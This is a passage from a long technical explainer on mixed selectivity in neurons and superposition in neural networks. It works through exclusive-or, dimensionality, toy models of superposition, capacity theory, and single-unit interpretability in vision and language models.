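Conjunctive grid cells mix position with movement, apparently because a circuit needs both to update the animal's position. An older account explains mixed selectivity in general by its usefulness for computation. A linear readout can compute a nonlinear function of several variables only if some of the neurons it reads already combine those variables nonlinearly. Tye and colleagues trace the idea to Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, an early learning network. Its original version had a layer of units with random connections to the inputs, and the readout often could not do the task without the mixtures these units produced.

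### Exclusive-or

The simplest function of this kind is exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of two binary variables is 1. In the photographs, it is 1 for the unusual pairings, a cow on sand or a camel on grass.

Suppose a readout of the two modular neurons fires when w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ exceeds a threshold θ. It must fire for a cow on sand and for a camel on grass, so w₂ > θ and w₁ > θ. It must stay silent for a cow on grass, so θ ≥ 0, and for a camel on sand, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ. But if both weights exceed θ, their sum exceeds 2θ, which is at least θ because θ ≥ 0, so no choice of weights and threshold works.

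Adding a conjunction neuron c = s₁ × s₂, which is active only for a camel on sand, solves the problem:

| Photograph | s₁ | s₂ | c | s₁ + s₂ − 2c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cow on sand | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Camel on grass | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Camel on sand | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A linearly mixed neuron would not have helped, because any readout that includes it still compares a weighted sum of s₁ and s₂ with a threshold. The computational account therefore explains only nonlinear mixing. Linear mixing needs another explanation, such as the energy it can save when some combinations of the variables never occur.

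Animals face problems like exclusive-or outside the laboratory. Tye and colleagues describe a mouse that smells banana or strawberry on a companion's breath and later finds one of the two fruits. The smell shows which fruit is safe, so the mouse needs both the smell and the fruit to decide, and it should eat only if they match.

### Counting what a readout can do

The dimensionality of a representation is the smallest number of coordinate axes needed to specify the positions of all its activity patterns. The patterns for the four photographs form a square in the modular code, so its dimensionality is two. Adding the conjunction neuron turns the square into a tetrahedron, which raises the dimensionality to three.

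Shattering dimensionality is the number of ways a linear readout can divide the conditions into two groups. Four photographs can be divided in seven ways. Four of these separate one photograph from the rest, one separates the animals, one separates the grounds, and one is exclusive-or. A linear readout of the modular code can make every division except exclusive-or, while a linear readout of the tetrahedron can make all seven. Many papers instead report a linear readout's average accuracy over such divisions.

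The proportion of failures, one in seven here, grows quickly with the number of variables. The next table counts every way of assigning "fire" or "stay silent" to each condition, including the two trivial ones in which the readout always fires or never fires.

| Binary variables | Conditions | Possible assignments | Possible from modular neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 14 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 | 104 |
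| 4 | 16 | 65,536 | 1,882 |

With four variables, a linear readout of modular neurons can carry out fewer than 3% of the assignments.

Nonlinear neurons add dimensions only if they differ. A hundred copies of one such neuron add only one dimension. Kaufman, Benna and colleagues (2022), in *The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries*, also point out that dimensionality, unlike the classification of single neurons, does not depend on the experimenter's list of variables.

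Fully mixing V binary variables takes about 2ⱽ neurons, or roughly a million for 20 variables, so no brain could mix everything. Tye and colleagues argue that this is rarely necessary, because different tasks tend to use different variables. If one task uses ten of the 20 variables and another uses the other ten, about 2¹⁰ + 2¹⁰ = 2,048 neurons are enough. The brain would then need a way to select the relevant variables for each task, and they suggest that rhythmic activity or neuromodulators (chemicals that change how neurons respond) could do this.

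### Dimensionality in monkeys that remember two objects

In *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013) measured dimensionality in Warden and Miller's recordings of 237 prefrontal neurons from two monkeys. The monkeys saw one of four objects and, after a delay, one of the other three. After another delay, they had to show that they remembered both objects and their order. In recognition blocks, they released a bar when a test sequence matched the one they had seen. In recall blocks, three objects appeared on a screen, and the monkeys looked at the two they had seen in the right order. The two tasks, four possible first objects and three possible second objects make 24 conditions.

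Many neurons had nonlinear mixed selectivity. One neuron, for example, responded to a particular first object, but more strongly in recognition blocks. To test how much information such combinations carry, Rigotti and colleagues added noise that gave each neuron the same average response in both tasks but preserved the differences between individual conditions. A linear readout of the population could still identify the task, and did so more accurately later in the trial.

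They estimated dimensionality by counting how many assignments of the 24 conditions to two classes a linear readout could carry out on held-out trials, then taking the logarithm to base 2. During the second delay the count approached 2²⁴, the number of possible assignments, so the estimate approached its maximum of 24. Simulated modular neurons with the same level of noise gave an estimate below 8. This is expected, because a code that only adds up the contributions of the task and the two objects has at most seven dimensions, one for the task and three for each object.

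The estimate of 24 relies on an extrapolation. To simulate larger populations, Rigotti and colleagues created extra neurons by swapping the objects' labels in the recordings, so a neuron that preferred object A could also serve as one that preferred object B. They checked that this did not add artificial dimensions, but they assumed that the prefrontal cortex has neurons with all the relabelled preferences.

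The evidence linking dimensionality to behaviour comes from the recall task, the only one with enough errors to analyse. In 121 neurons with sufficient data, the estimated dimensionality was close to 12, the number of task conditions, on correct trials and significantly lower on error trials. A readout trained on correct trials identified both objects equally well on error trials, so the monkeys had not simply forgotten them. Removing the nonlinear part of each neuron's selectivity eliminated the difference in dimensionality between correct and error trials, while removing the linear part left it intact.

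This is a correlation, and a lapse of attention could both disrupt the nonlinear responses and cause the error. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* makes that explanation less likely for at least one task, in which mice ran a maze where the rewarded direction was the exclusive-or of two visual cues. Cells in the retrosplenial cortex, an area involved in navigation, carried 86% less information about the exclusive-or when the mice chose wrongly. The error trials were interspersed with correct ones and took about as long, so the mice appeared to be engaged in the task.

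Some of the mixing in the monkeys' neurons may arise because certain object pairs never occurred. The second object always differed from the first, which ruled out four of the 16 possible pairs, and the energy theory predicts some mixing when combinations are missing. But the missing pairs don't explain the additional dimensions, because the theory's exact condition concerns linear codes, and linear mixing cannot raise the dimensionality above seven.

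### Separating conditions and generalising across them

High dimensionality can make generalisation harder. If a neuron's response to the animal depends on the ground, a readout trained on animals on sand may not work for animals on grass. Researchers test cross-condition generalisation by training a linear readout on some conditions and testing it on others. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* gives the example of a readout that learns to tell circles from triangles using red shapes and is then tested on blue ones. If the readout succeeds on the new conditions, the representation is called abstract for the variable it decodes.

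The photographs show how this drawback arises. The third neuron's activity is g × s₁ × s₂, where g is the strength of its response. A readout is trained to tell cows from camels using only photographs on sand, with its boundary halfway between the two activity patterns, and is then tested on grass. The table shows how far the pattern for a camel on grass lies on the correct side of that boundary, and the width of the gap between the two groups in exclusive-or. Larger numbers mean the readout can tolerate more noise.

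| Strength g | Gap for exclusive-or | Camel on grass, distance past boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| ½ | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.58 | −0.67 |

A stronger conjunction makes exclusive-or easier to read out but generalisation harder. At g = 2, the readout misclassifies a camel on grass as a cow. At g = ½, the code supports both exclusive-or and generalisation, each with a smaller margin than it could have alone. The code has three dimensions in every row except the first, so dimensionality alone does not determine whether it generalises.

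In *The Geometry of Abstraction in the Hippocampus and Prefrontal Cortex*, Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) recorded neurons in monkeys doing a task with visible and hidden variables. In both brain areas, readouts for several variables generalised to conditions they had not been trained on, and the same populations of neurons also had high shattering dimensionality. Simulated networks had both properties too. The geometry changed with events in the task and with the monkeys' performance.

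More recent recordings have also found generalisation in populations of mixed neurons. Chericoni, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*, recorded from people who used a joystick to chase virtual prey. Single neurons mixed the positions of the player, the prey and a predator with the direction of the player's gaze, yet the population code allowed generalisation across position and gaze. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, monkeys learned an exclusive-or task that combined shape with a colour cue for context. Early in learning, a cell's context preference with one pair of colours did not predict its preference with a second pair (correlation −0.15, not significant). After learning, the correlation was 0.37, and a readout of context trained on one pair of colours worked on the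 other.

These studies do not show that an animal gives up one ability to gain the other. *Cerebellar output shapes cortical preparatory activity during motor adaptation* comes closer, because high-frequency stimulation in that study raised the dimensionality of cortical activity before a movement and reduced cross-condition generalisation. But the stimulation disturbed the cortex, and the extra dimensions may not have been useful for any computation.

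Kaufman and colleagues explain that nonlinear codes can be more sensitive to noise, because a modest change in firing rates may make one condition's pattern resemble another's. In other cases, the extra distance between patterns makes a code more robust.

### How training leads to either outcome

If mixing serves computation, changing a network's task should change how its units mix variables. Johnston and Fusi (2024) tested this in *Modular representations emerge in neural networks trained to perform context-dependent tasks*, using tasks whose rule depends on the context. For example, a shopper may want ripe bananas for a snack now but unripe ones for later in the week, so whether to pick a banana is the exclusive-or of its ripeness and the shopper's plan.

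The networks had one hidden layer and made decisions in two contexts. Typically, three variables mattered for the decisions and four did not. Johnston and Fusi varied the number of decisions required in each context and the form of the input. At one extreme, each input variable had its own direction. At the other, each input dimension corresponded to one combination of values, so the input was already nonlinearly mixed.

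| Input | Few decisions per context | Many decisions per context |
|---|---|---|
| Variables separate | Units specific to one context | Units specific to one context |
| Variables already mixed | No organisation by context | Separate directions for each context, but no separate units |

Johnston and Fusi call the first row "explicitly modular", but most of these units are not modular neurons. A unit that responds to ripeness only when the shopper wants a snack depends nonlinearly on both ripeness and context. The units form clusters by context, which makes the representation categorical. Task structure therefore causes specialisation in these networks by producing a particular kind of mixed neuron. Clusters also do not imply that different groups of neurons encode different variables. Kaufman and colleagues describe recordings from the rat orbitofrontal cortex in which neurons formed clear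 clusters, yet every task variable could be read from every cluster.

The units divide by context because, when the input variables are separate, the hidden layer has to break the problem into parts that a linear readout can solve. Suppose the shopper decides on ripeness and the fruit also varies in size. Dividing the units by context works because the rule within each context is simple. Dividing them by ripeness also works, since the shopper picks ripe fruit if it is for now and unripe fruit if it is for later. Dividing them by size fails because the exclusive-or problem remains for both large and small fruit. If the shopper also makes a decision that depends on size in the same way, such as putting large fruit in the basket now and small fruit later, only the division by context works for both decisions.

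Each added decision tends to rule out more of the alternatives. Johnston and Fusi calculated how quickly this happens and predicted that networks with more decisions, or with more relevant variables, would give the contexts more clearly separate directions. Simulations confirmed both predictions when the input variables were separate. When the input was already mixed, a linear readout could solve the problem from the start, and having more relevant variables made the directions less clearly separate.

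For inputs between the two extremes, the outcome depended on which part of the input the network learned from faster. Johnston and Fusi trained some networks on only the unmixed part and others on only the mixed part. In networks trained on the full input, context-specific units began to disappear at about the point where learning from the mixed part became faster. Unlike an explanation based on energy use, this one depends on which code gains an early advantage in training.

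Flesch, Juechems and colleagues (2022), in *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks*, found that the variance of a network's initial weights also determined the geometry of its representations. When the initial weights are large, training can leave the hidden layer's random mixtures mostly unchanged and adjust the readout. When they are small, the hidden units come to emphasise the features that matter in each context. Brain imaging of people doing the same kind of task showed representations in the frontal and parietal cortex that resembled those in the networks with small initial weights.

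In Johnston and Fusi's networks, separate input variables led to faster learning of a new context that shared its rules with an old one. Mixed inputs could speed up learning of a context with unrelated rules, although the advantage varied with the number of decisions the network already knew. *When and why modular representations emerge* (Johnston and Fusi, 2026) extends the main result to complex behaviour in general, with context-dependent tasks as an example, but still requires low-dimensional input.

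A network that learns many tasks without a context-dependent rule can develop an abstract representation instead. *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks* (Johnston and Fusi, 2023) reports this in feedforward networks, with both supervised and reinforcement learning.

Recurrent networks can learn roughly 20 standard laboratory tasks together, and they reuse parts of their solutions across tasks. *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (2024) identifies these parts as patterns of activity over time, each of which carries out one computation, such as settling into a stable state to hold a memory. The Transmitter's *Neural-network analysis posits how brains build skills* compares them to Lego bricks, which the network recombines for each task. The computations are modular, but each pattern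 can involve many units, and each unit may still mix variables. Networks that learn the tasks one at a time, with a method that protects earlier learning, can form markedly different representations from networks that learn them all at once. Prefrontal recordings from monkeys making context-dependent decisions are consistent with the one-at-a-time networks.

### Computation and energy together

The energy and computational accounts are compatible, as the earlier example with s₃ = s₁ × s₂ shows. When s₁ and s₂ take the values −1 and 1, s₃ is −1 exactly when they differ, so reading s₃ is the same as reading their exclusive-or. The modular code and the code with one neuron per condition both arrange the four conditions in a regular tetrahedron of the same size, so a linear readout can compute the same functions from either. The second code uses less energy, and each of its neurons mixes s₁ and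 s₂ nonlinearly. The required outputs determine which functions must be readable, and the best code is the one that makes them readable with the least energy.

The accounts differ over whether mixing is useful when no current output needs it. Tye and colleagues suggest that diverse nonlinear mixing is valuable when a population's next task is unpredictable, since learning a new task then requires only a new readout. An energy-efficient code would leave out the unused neurons. For four equally common photographs, adding c to the modular code raises the average squared activity from 1 to 1.25, which is worthwhile only if something eventually reads c. Conversely, Dorrell's *Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations Depends on Task Variable Range Independence* describes several settings in which neurons mix variables, or appear to, without any need for a complex nonlinear readout.

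An experiment could separate these causes by varying which combinations an animal sees and which judgements it makes. Every animal would report both variables, and some would also judge whether the pairing was unusual. Removing one combination, such as cows on sand, would introduce the energetic reason for mixing. It would also remove the computational reason, because the only unusual photograph left would be a camel on grass, which the modular neurons can identify as s₁ − s₂ > ½.

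| Combinations | Judgement of unusual pairs | Energy account | Computational account |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | No | Modular | No need to mix now, but mixing would help with later tasks |
| All four | Yes | Nonlinear mixing | Nonlinear mixing |
| Three | No | Some mixing | No need to mix now |
| Three | Yes | Some mixing | No need to mix now |

The first row would be the best test of whether the brain keeps spare mixtures for later use. Panichello and Buschman's colour task comes close to this test, because the monkeys never had to combine the two independent colours. Some neurons responded to both colours, which fits the idea of a reserve better than that of a purely energetic code, although the recordings cannot show that anything uses those neurons.

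With only three conditions, a weighted sum plus a constant can match any pattern of responses, so the experiment could reveal mixing in the last two rows but not whether it was nonlinear. Variables with more than two values would avoid this problem. The experimenters would also have to record before training begins. Johnston and Fusi predict that an animal's initial representation strongly influences the one it learns, and that training may change little in the frontal cortex, where activity is often already high-dimensional.

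## Mixing that comes from too few neurons

The energy and computational accounts both assume that a network has as many neurons as it needs. A network with fewer neurons than source variables must either leave some variables out or store several in overlapping directions, which is called superposition.

### The toy model

Elhage, Hume and colleagues studied this choice in *Toy Models of Superposition* with a network that squeezes n variables through a layer of m units, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to recover them:

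h = Wx,  x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column wᵢ of W is the direction in which the hidden layer stores variable i, and b holds one constant per output. Each variable is sparse. It is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the average of

Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − xᵢ′)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of variable i. Written out, each output is

xᵢ′ = ReLU(|wᵢ|²xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ·wⱼ)xⱼ + bᵢ)

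The sum over the other variables is called interference. It is zero if all the directions are at right angles to each other, but at most m directions can be.

The smallest case has two variables and one hidden unit. The unit can store the first variable alone (weights 1 and 0), the second alone, or both with opposite signs (weights 1 and −1). If it stores both and only one is active, both outputs are correct, because the interference is negative and the ReLU sets it to zero. If both are active, they partly cancel and both outputs are too low.

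Let p = 1 − S be the probability that a variable is active. If the variables are equally important, dropping one adds an expected squared error equal to its variance, p/3 − p²/4, because the best constant guess is its mean. Sharing the unit instead adds an expected squared error of p²/3.

| Probability active, p | Loss if one variable is dropped | Loss if both share the unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.333 |
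| 0.5 | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.003 |

Sharing is better when p is below 4/7, or about 0.57. If one variable is only a tenth as important as the other, the threshold falls to 0.16. Above the threshold, the unit encodes only the more important variable. Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks at each combination of sparsity and importance and found the same three outcomes, with sharp transitions between them.

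A network without the ReLU never benefits from superposition, because negative interference produces errors as large as those from positive interference. The best it can do is store the m most important variables.

### Five variables in two dimensions

A network with two hidden units, given five variables of different importance, stored more of them when they were active less often. When the variables were always active, it stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each variable was zero 80% of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the two variables in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

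Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, and non-neighbouring ones are 144 degrees apart. Suppose the variables are equally important and only the first is active, with a value of 1. The last column of the table uses slightly longer direction vectors (|wᵢ|² = 1.2) and a constant of −0.2.

| Output | No ReLU | ReLU | ReLU, constant of −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active variable | 1 | 1 | 1 |
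| Each of two neighbours | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| Each of two others | −0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| Total squared error | 1.50 | 0.19 | 0.06 |

Without the ReLU, the error of 1.50 is worse than the error of 1 from not storing the variable. With the ReLU, the pentagon is slightly better than two opposite pairs, which have an average error of 0.20 (no error for four variables and an error of 1 for the fifth). The negative constant makes this advantage much larger, but it also makes weakly active variables come out too low, so that a value of 0.5 becomes 0.4.

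The pentagon works badly when two variables that are not neighbours are active together. If the first and third both equal 1, their directions add up to 0.62 times the direction of the second, which lies between them. The hidden layer then has the same activity as if only the second variable were active, with a value of 0.62. At 90% sparsity, two or more of the five variables are active in 8% of inputs, compared with 33% for exactly one, so the network can tolerate this error.

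The arrangement also depends on differences between variables. Five equally important variables that were each active 5% of the time formed a regular pentagon. When one was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution arranged the other four in two opposite pairs and left the rare one out.

### Correlated variables

Elhage and colleagues also trained networks on pairs of variables that were always active together but had independent values. The networks stored the two members of a pair at right angles if there was room, side by side if there was less, and only as their sum if there was less still. They stored variables that were never active together in opposite directions. The resulting interference causes no error, because it always falls on an inactive variable, where the ReLU removes it.

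In these experiments, interference is mostly something to avoid. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, showed that it can also help. Take two variables that always have the same value x, and store both in one hidden unit with weights of 1/√2. Each output is then

½x₁ + ½x₂ = x

Half of each correct answer comes from the other variable. The squared weights add up to 1, but they would add up to 2 if the variables were stored separately. A penalty on weights therefore favours the shared direction.

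To test this on realistic correlations, Prieto and colleagues trained the same kind of network on 10,000 variables, each recording whether a particular word appeared in a Wikipedia passage. The months of the year formed a circle in the hidden layer because neighbouring months tend to appear together, and a linear readout explained 98% of their variance. The network could hardly reconstruct "Beatles" when it was the only word present, but the other words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the test passages that contained it.

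The network still needed the ReLU for most words. With 800 hidden units, a linear readout could explain at least half the variance of the 522 most frequent words, while another 4,073 words reached that level only with a nonlinear readout. The difference between linear and nonlinear readouts matters because, according to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), the theory of superposition is mainly about how wide a layer must be for its variables to be recoverable, and by which kind of decoder.

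These findings differ from the preference for right angles because the data differ. Elhage's paired variables were active at the same times but otherwise unrelated, so each still carried a lot of separate information. Word counts are more redundant, so a few directions can capture much of their variation. Prieto and colleagues do not yet have a full mathematical account of when a network uses interference and when it filters it out.

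It may also be better to measure how often variables are active together than how correlated they are. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) analyses sparse autoencoders, which researchers train to break a network's activity into many rarely active units. It concludes that these units become mixed when variables are often active together, whether or not they are correlated. For example, two independent variables that are each active 60% of the time are both active in 36% of inputs, compared with only 1% for two perfectly correlated variables that are each active 1% of the time.

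### Neurons with their own nonlinearity

The hidden layer of the basic toy model has no privileged basis, so its single units have no special meaning. To study neurons, Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer:

h = ReLU(Wx),  x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

They used ten variables of decreasing importance and five neurons. At each sparsity level, they trained 1,000 networks and examined the one with the lowest loss.

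| Probability active | Single-variable neurons | Mixed neurons | Variables stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 0.15 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| 0.12 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| 0.05 to 0.08 | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| 0.04 or less | 0 | 5 | 10 |

The same layer can therefore contain both kinds of neuron. At intermediate sparsity, the most important variables keep their own neurons, while less important ones share neurons. In the sparsest case, each variable activates its own pair of neurons, so five neurons can represent ten variables because they form ten pairs.

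Elhage and colleagues point out a weakness in this model. Copying the input doesn't require a nonlinear hidden layer, so training eliminates the ReLU's effect where possible. If the hidden neurons have adjustable constants, for example, training makes these large enough that the neurons behave linearly. The researchers therefore also trained networks to output the absolute value of each variable, which requires the ReLU because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). They found that networks could do such calculations in superposition too.

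### Capacity as a limited budget

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, explain the three outcomes as the result of dividing up a budget. They define the capacity of variable i as

Cᵢ = (wᵢ·wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

This is the fraction of a dimension that the variable gets. It is 1 for a variable at right angles to all others, 1/2 for each member of an opposite pair, and 1/(1 + 0.19 + 1.31) = 2/5 for each variable in the pentagon. The capacities can't add up to more than the number of dimensions.

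A network that minimises its loss should give capacity to whichever variable reduces the loss most. If each addition of capacity to a variable helps less than the last, several variables end up sharing the capacity, each with the same marginal benefit. If each addition helps more than the last, the loss is lower when some variables get a whole dimension and others get no capacity.

To find out which case applies, Scherlis and colleagues solved a model that must compute a weighted sum of squares, Σᵢ vᵢxᵢ², with too few neurons. The variables are independent, with a mean of zero and a variance of 1. The average loss is

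(k − 1) Σᵢ (|wᵢ|² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

The first term measures how badly the network represents each variable, and the second measures interference. The kurtosis k is the average of x⁴, which is high for variables that are usually zero but occasionally large. A high kurtosis makes the first term more important, so the network ends up with more interference. Sharing occurs only if k is above 3.

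For variables that are zero most of the time and otherwise spread evenly around zero, the kurtosis is k = 9/(5p), so sharing requires p below 0.6. At p = 0.1, k is 18. The table applies their solution to six variables in three dimensions, five of them with an importance of 1.

| Importance of sixth variable | Capacity it receives |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.74 |
| 2.5 | 1 |

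Trained networks with three different activation functions produced similar patterns. The theory also explains why the number of variables per neuron depends on the network's design. In Elhage's model, the variables often form small groups, such as opposite pairs, and the groups don't interfere with each other. With suitable axes, each neuron has to mix only a few variables. In the sum-of-squares model, all the sharing variables form one large group, so each neuron mixes many.

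Even a variable with a capacity of 1 may be spread over several neurons, because rotating the hidden layer leaves every Cᵢ unchanged.

Training penalties also affect the allocation. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) found that, in toy models with 1,000 variables, the lengths of the directions clustered around 0 and 1, and more frequent variables were better represented. Weight decay, which shrinks weights during training, reliably changed how many variables the network stored.

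### When blended patterns become ambiguous

Cognitive scientists had already studied the opposite pressure, toward selective neurons. In *Neural Networks Learn Highly Selective Representations in Order to Overcome the Superposition Catastrophe*, Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2014) start from the fact that short-term memory must keep several items, such as words or faces, active at once. If each item is a pattern spread over shared neurons, the patterns can blend into a single ambiguous pattern.

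Suppose four words each activate two of four neurons:

| Word | Active neurons |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 |
| B | 3, 4 |
| C | 1, 3 |
| D | 2, 4 |

Each word alone is easy to identify. But A and B together activate all four neurons, and so do C and D, so the two pairs can't be told apart. This confusion can't arise if every word has its own neuron. An example from the University of Bristol uses names such as MONICA and JOEY, which remain distinct when their units are active together.

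Bowers and colleagues trained a recurrent network to hold several words at once, and it learned highly selective units. *Superposition Catastrophe*, a reader's notes on the paper, adds that the vocabulary had 30 words and that selective units did not appear when ambiguity was impossible. If the notes are accurate, this comparison is the best evidence that ambiguity caused the selectivity, since recurrence or training on words could otherwise explain it.

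The pentagon has the same problem, because the first and third variables together look like the second. The two models' results differ mainly because their items coincide at different rates. Elhage's networks mix variables that are rarely active together, while Bowers's network had to hold several words at once. Elhage's networks can also drop variables that become active too often to share neurons, but a memory network can't drop words it has to report.

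Garagnani (2024) argues in *On the ability of standard and brain-constrained deep neural networks to support cognitive superposition* that standard feedforward networks can't keep several concepts active at once. This doesn't seem to be true of every feedforward network, since the toy model recovers variables that are active at the same time without error if their directions are at right angles.

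### Why the range theory gives the opposite answer

Dorrell and colleagues assume that there are more neurons than variables and that a linear readout can reconstruct the variables perfectly. For sparse, independent variables, their theory therefore predicts modular neurons, whereas the toy model predicts that variables share neurons.

For example, let two independent variables each equal 1 in 10% of inputs and 0 otherwise. All four combinations occur, so the variables are range independent. Two modular neurons have an activity energy of 0.20. The mixed neurons (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and (s₁ − s₂ + 1)/√2, which have the same total squared weights, have an energy of 0.70. The range theory favours the modular pair because it uses less energy.

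With one hidden unit, the toy model must either drop one of the two variables or store both in the same unit. Dropping one gives an average squared error of 0.09. Storing both with opposite signs causes errors only when both are active, which happens in 1% of inputs, so the average error is lower, at 0.02. With a second unit, the model can give each variable its own direction and make no errors.

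In the range theory, the network must perfectly reconstruct the input with both variables active, however rare it is. In the toy model, errors on that rare input add little to the loss. The number of neurons does not fully explain the difference between the theories, because Dorrell and colleagues found that their own networks also began to mix variables when errors on rare inputs were penalized only lightly.

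Some forms of superposition require extra firing in a brain. Firing rates can't be negative, so a neuron that stores two variables with opposite signs needs a baseline rate. In this example, the neuron s₁ − s₂ + 1 fires at its baseline for 82% of inputs, and its average squared activity is 1.18. A code in which every variable only increases firing, like the one with pairs of neurons, doesn't need a baseline.

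### Mixing by accident

A layer can contain mixed neurons even when it has enough neurons to represent each variable separately. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) trace this to the random initial weights. By chance, one neuron may start out more strongly correlated than any other with both dogs and aeroplanes. If training strengthens the most correlated neuron for each variable, that neuron can end up representing both.

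In the simplest version, only one variable is active in each input, and training penalises the sum of absolute activities. This penalty pushes all weights towards zero at the same rate, while the benefit of reconstructing a variable makes its larger weights grow faster, so each variable ends up on a single neuron. If two variables share a neuron with opposite signs, the output's ReLU removes the interference and training does not separate them. A penalty on squared activity would not separate them either. Because s₁ and s₂ are never both active, (s₁ − s₂)² = s₁² + s₂², so one shared neuron incurs the same penalty as two separate ones.

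Such accidents are common enough to matter. If n variables are each assigned at random to one of m neurons, the expected number of pairs that share a neuron is n(n − 1)/(2m). For 100 variables and 1,000 neurons, this is about five pairs, roughly half of which would have opposite signs.

This explanation depends heavily on the variables never being active together. If dogs and aeroplanes sometimes appear in the same picture, a neuron that stores them with opposite signs makes an error each time they do, and training can reduce the loss by moving one to an unused neuron. Accidental mixing should therefore be most common among variables that rarely or never occur together. These are also the variables most likely to share a neuron when neurons are scarce.

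A mixed neuron therefore doesn't show that a network has too few neurons. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three other possibilities: the network may represent variables along perpendicular directions that don't line up with neurons, it may represent them nonlinearly, or it may use a compositional code without separate features. Making the layer wider would help distinguish mixing caused by a shortage of neurons from mixing that arises by accident. Mixing caused by a shortage should largely disappear once there are enough neurons for every variable, whereas doubling the number of neurons should only halve the number of accidental collisions. Accidental mixing should also involve different variables when the network starts from different random weights. Lecomte and colleagues call for measurements of how much performance a network would lose by avoiding mixed neurons,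 since accidental mixing might be avoidable with little loss.

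## What single units encode in large trained networks

Natural photographs and text come without a list of the variables that generated them, so researchers studying large networks choose variables that people can recognise and look for units whose activity tracks them.

### Detectors in vision networks

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, used images in which people had labelled the areas showing 1,197 visual concepts, such as lamps, wheels and colours. For each unit in a convolutional network, they marked the 0.5% of image locations where it was most active. They then compared the marked area with the labelled area for each concept:

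score = area in both / area in either

A unit counted as a detector for its best-matching concept if the score was above 0.04.

They used this score to test whether individual units match concepts better than other directions in the same layer do. The last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, has 256 units. In a version trained to recognise scenes, randomly rotating this layer's representation reduced the number of different concepts with a detector by 80%, and smaller rotations caused smaller losses. Since a rotation removes no information, the loss must come from the change of axes. The longer *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) reports a significant drop in both networks it tested.

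Some later networks behave differently. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) applied the same test to ConvNeXt, a newer design, and to layers inside the building blocks of the ResNet-50 network. In both cases, the percentage of interpretable units tended to rise as the axes rotated away from the units.

A unit can also be a detector in this sense without being modular. If a unit's marked area and a concept's labelled area are the same size, a score of 0.04 requires only about 8% of the unit's area to fall on the concept. When a unit passes the threshold for several concepts, the method keeps only the best match. Bau and colleagues show one detector that responds to both horses and dogs. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a clearer case of mixing, a unit in the vision network InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat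 legs and the fronts of cars.

If units mix variables because there are too few units, a wider layer should contain more dedicated ones. Bau and colleagues tripled AlexNet's last convolutional layer to 768 units and found detectors for many more concepts, at similar accuracy. Widening it further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, added few new concepts. They suggest that AlexNet may be unable to separate more concepts, or that separating more would not help with the task. They also replaced the layers after the widened one, so the comparison with the original network does not isolate the effect of width.

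### Neurons in language models

Each layer of a language model contains a block of neurons, called an MLP, that reads from the residual stream, applies a nonlinearity and writes the result back. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) searched these neurons in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained classifiers to predict over 100 features of the text from only k neurons. Setting k = 1 identifies the single neuron that best indicates a feature.

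In tests on 21 two-word phrases, such as "social security", many neurons in early layers almost perfectly distinguished a phrase from either of its words in other phrases. On a wider range of text, however, the same neurons also fired for many unrelated phrases. Adding up the activity of three "social security" neurons separated that phrase almost perfectly from every other word pair observed, because few other phrases activated all three.

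The toy model of superposition predicts that variables will share neurons in this situation. There are far more phrases than neurons, and only one word pair can end at any given position in a text, so the variables are never active together.

Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in the middle layers of language models that seem to encode one variable, usually the kind of text. One fires on French text, and another fires on the word "return" only in the programming language Go. They set one neuron at a time to zero and measured how much worse the model predicted text. In the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons, removing a French neuron raised the loss on French text by 8% on average. In the largest, which has about 524,000, the increase was only 0.2%. The loss on other kinds of text barely changed.

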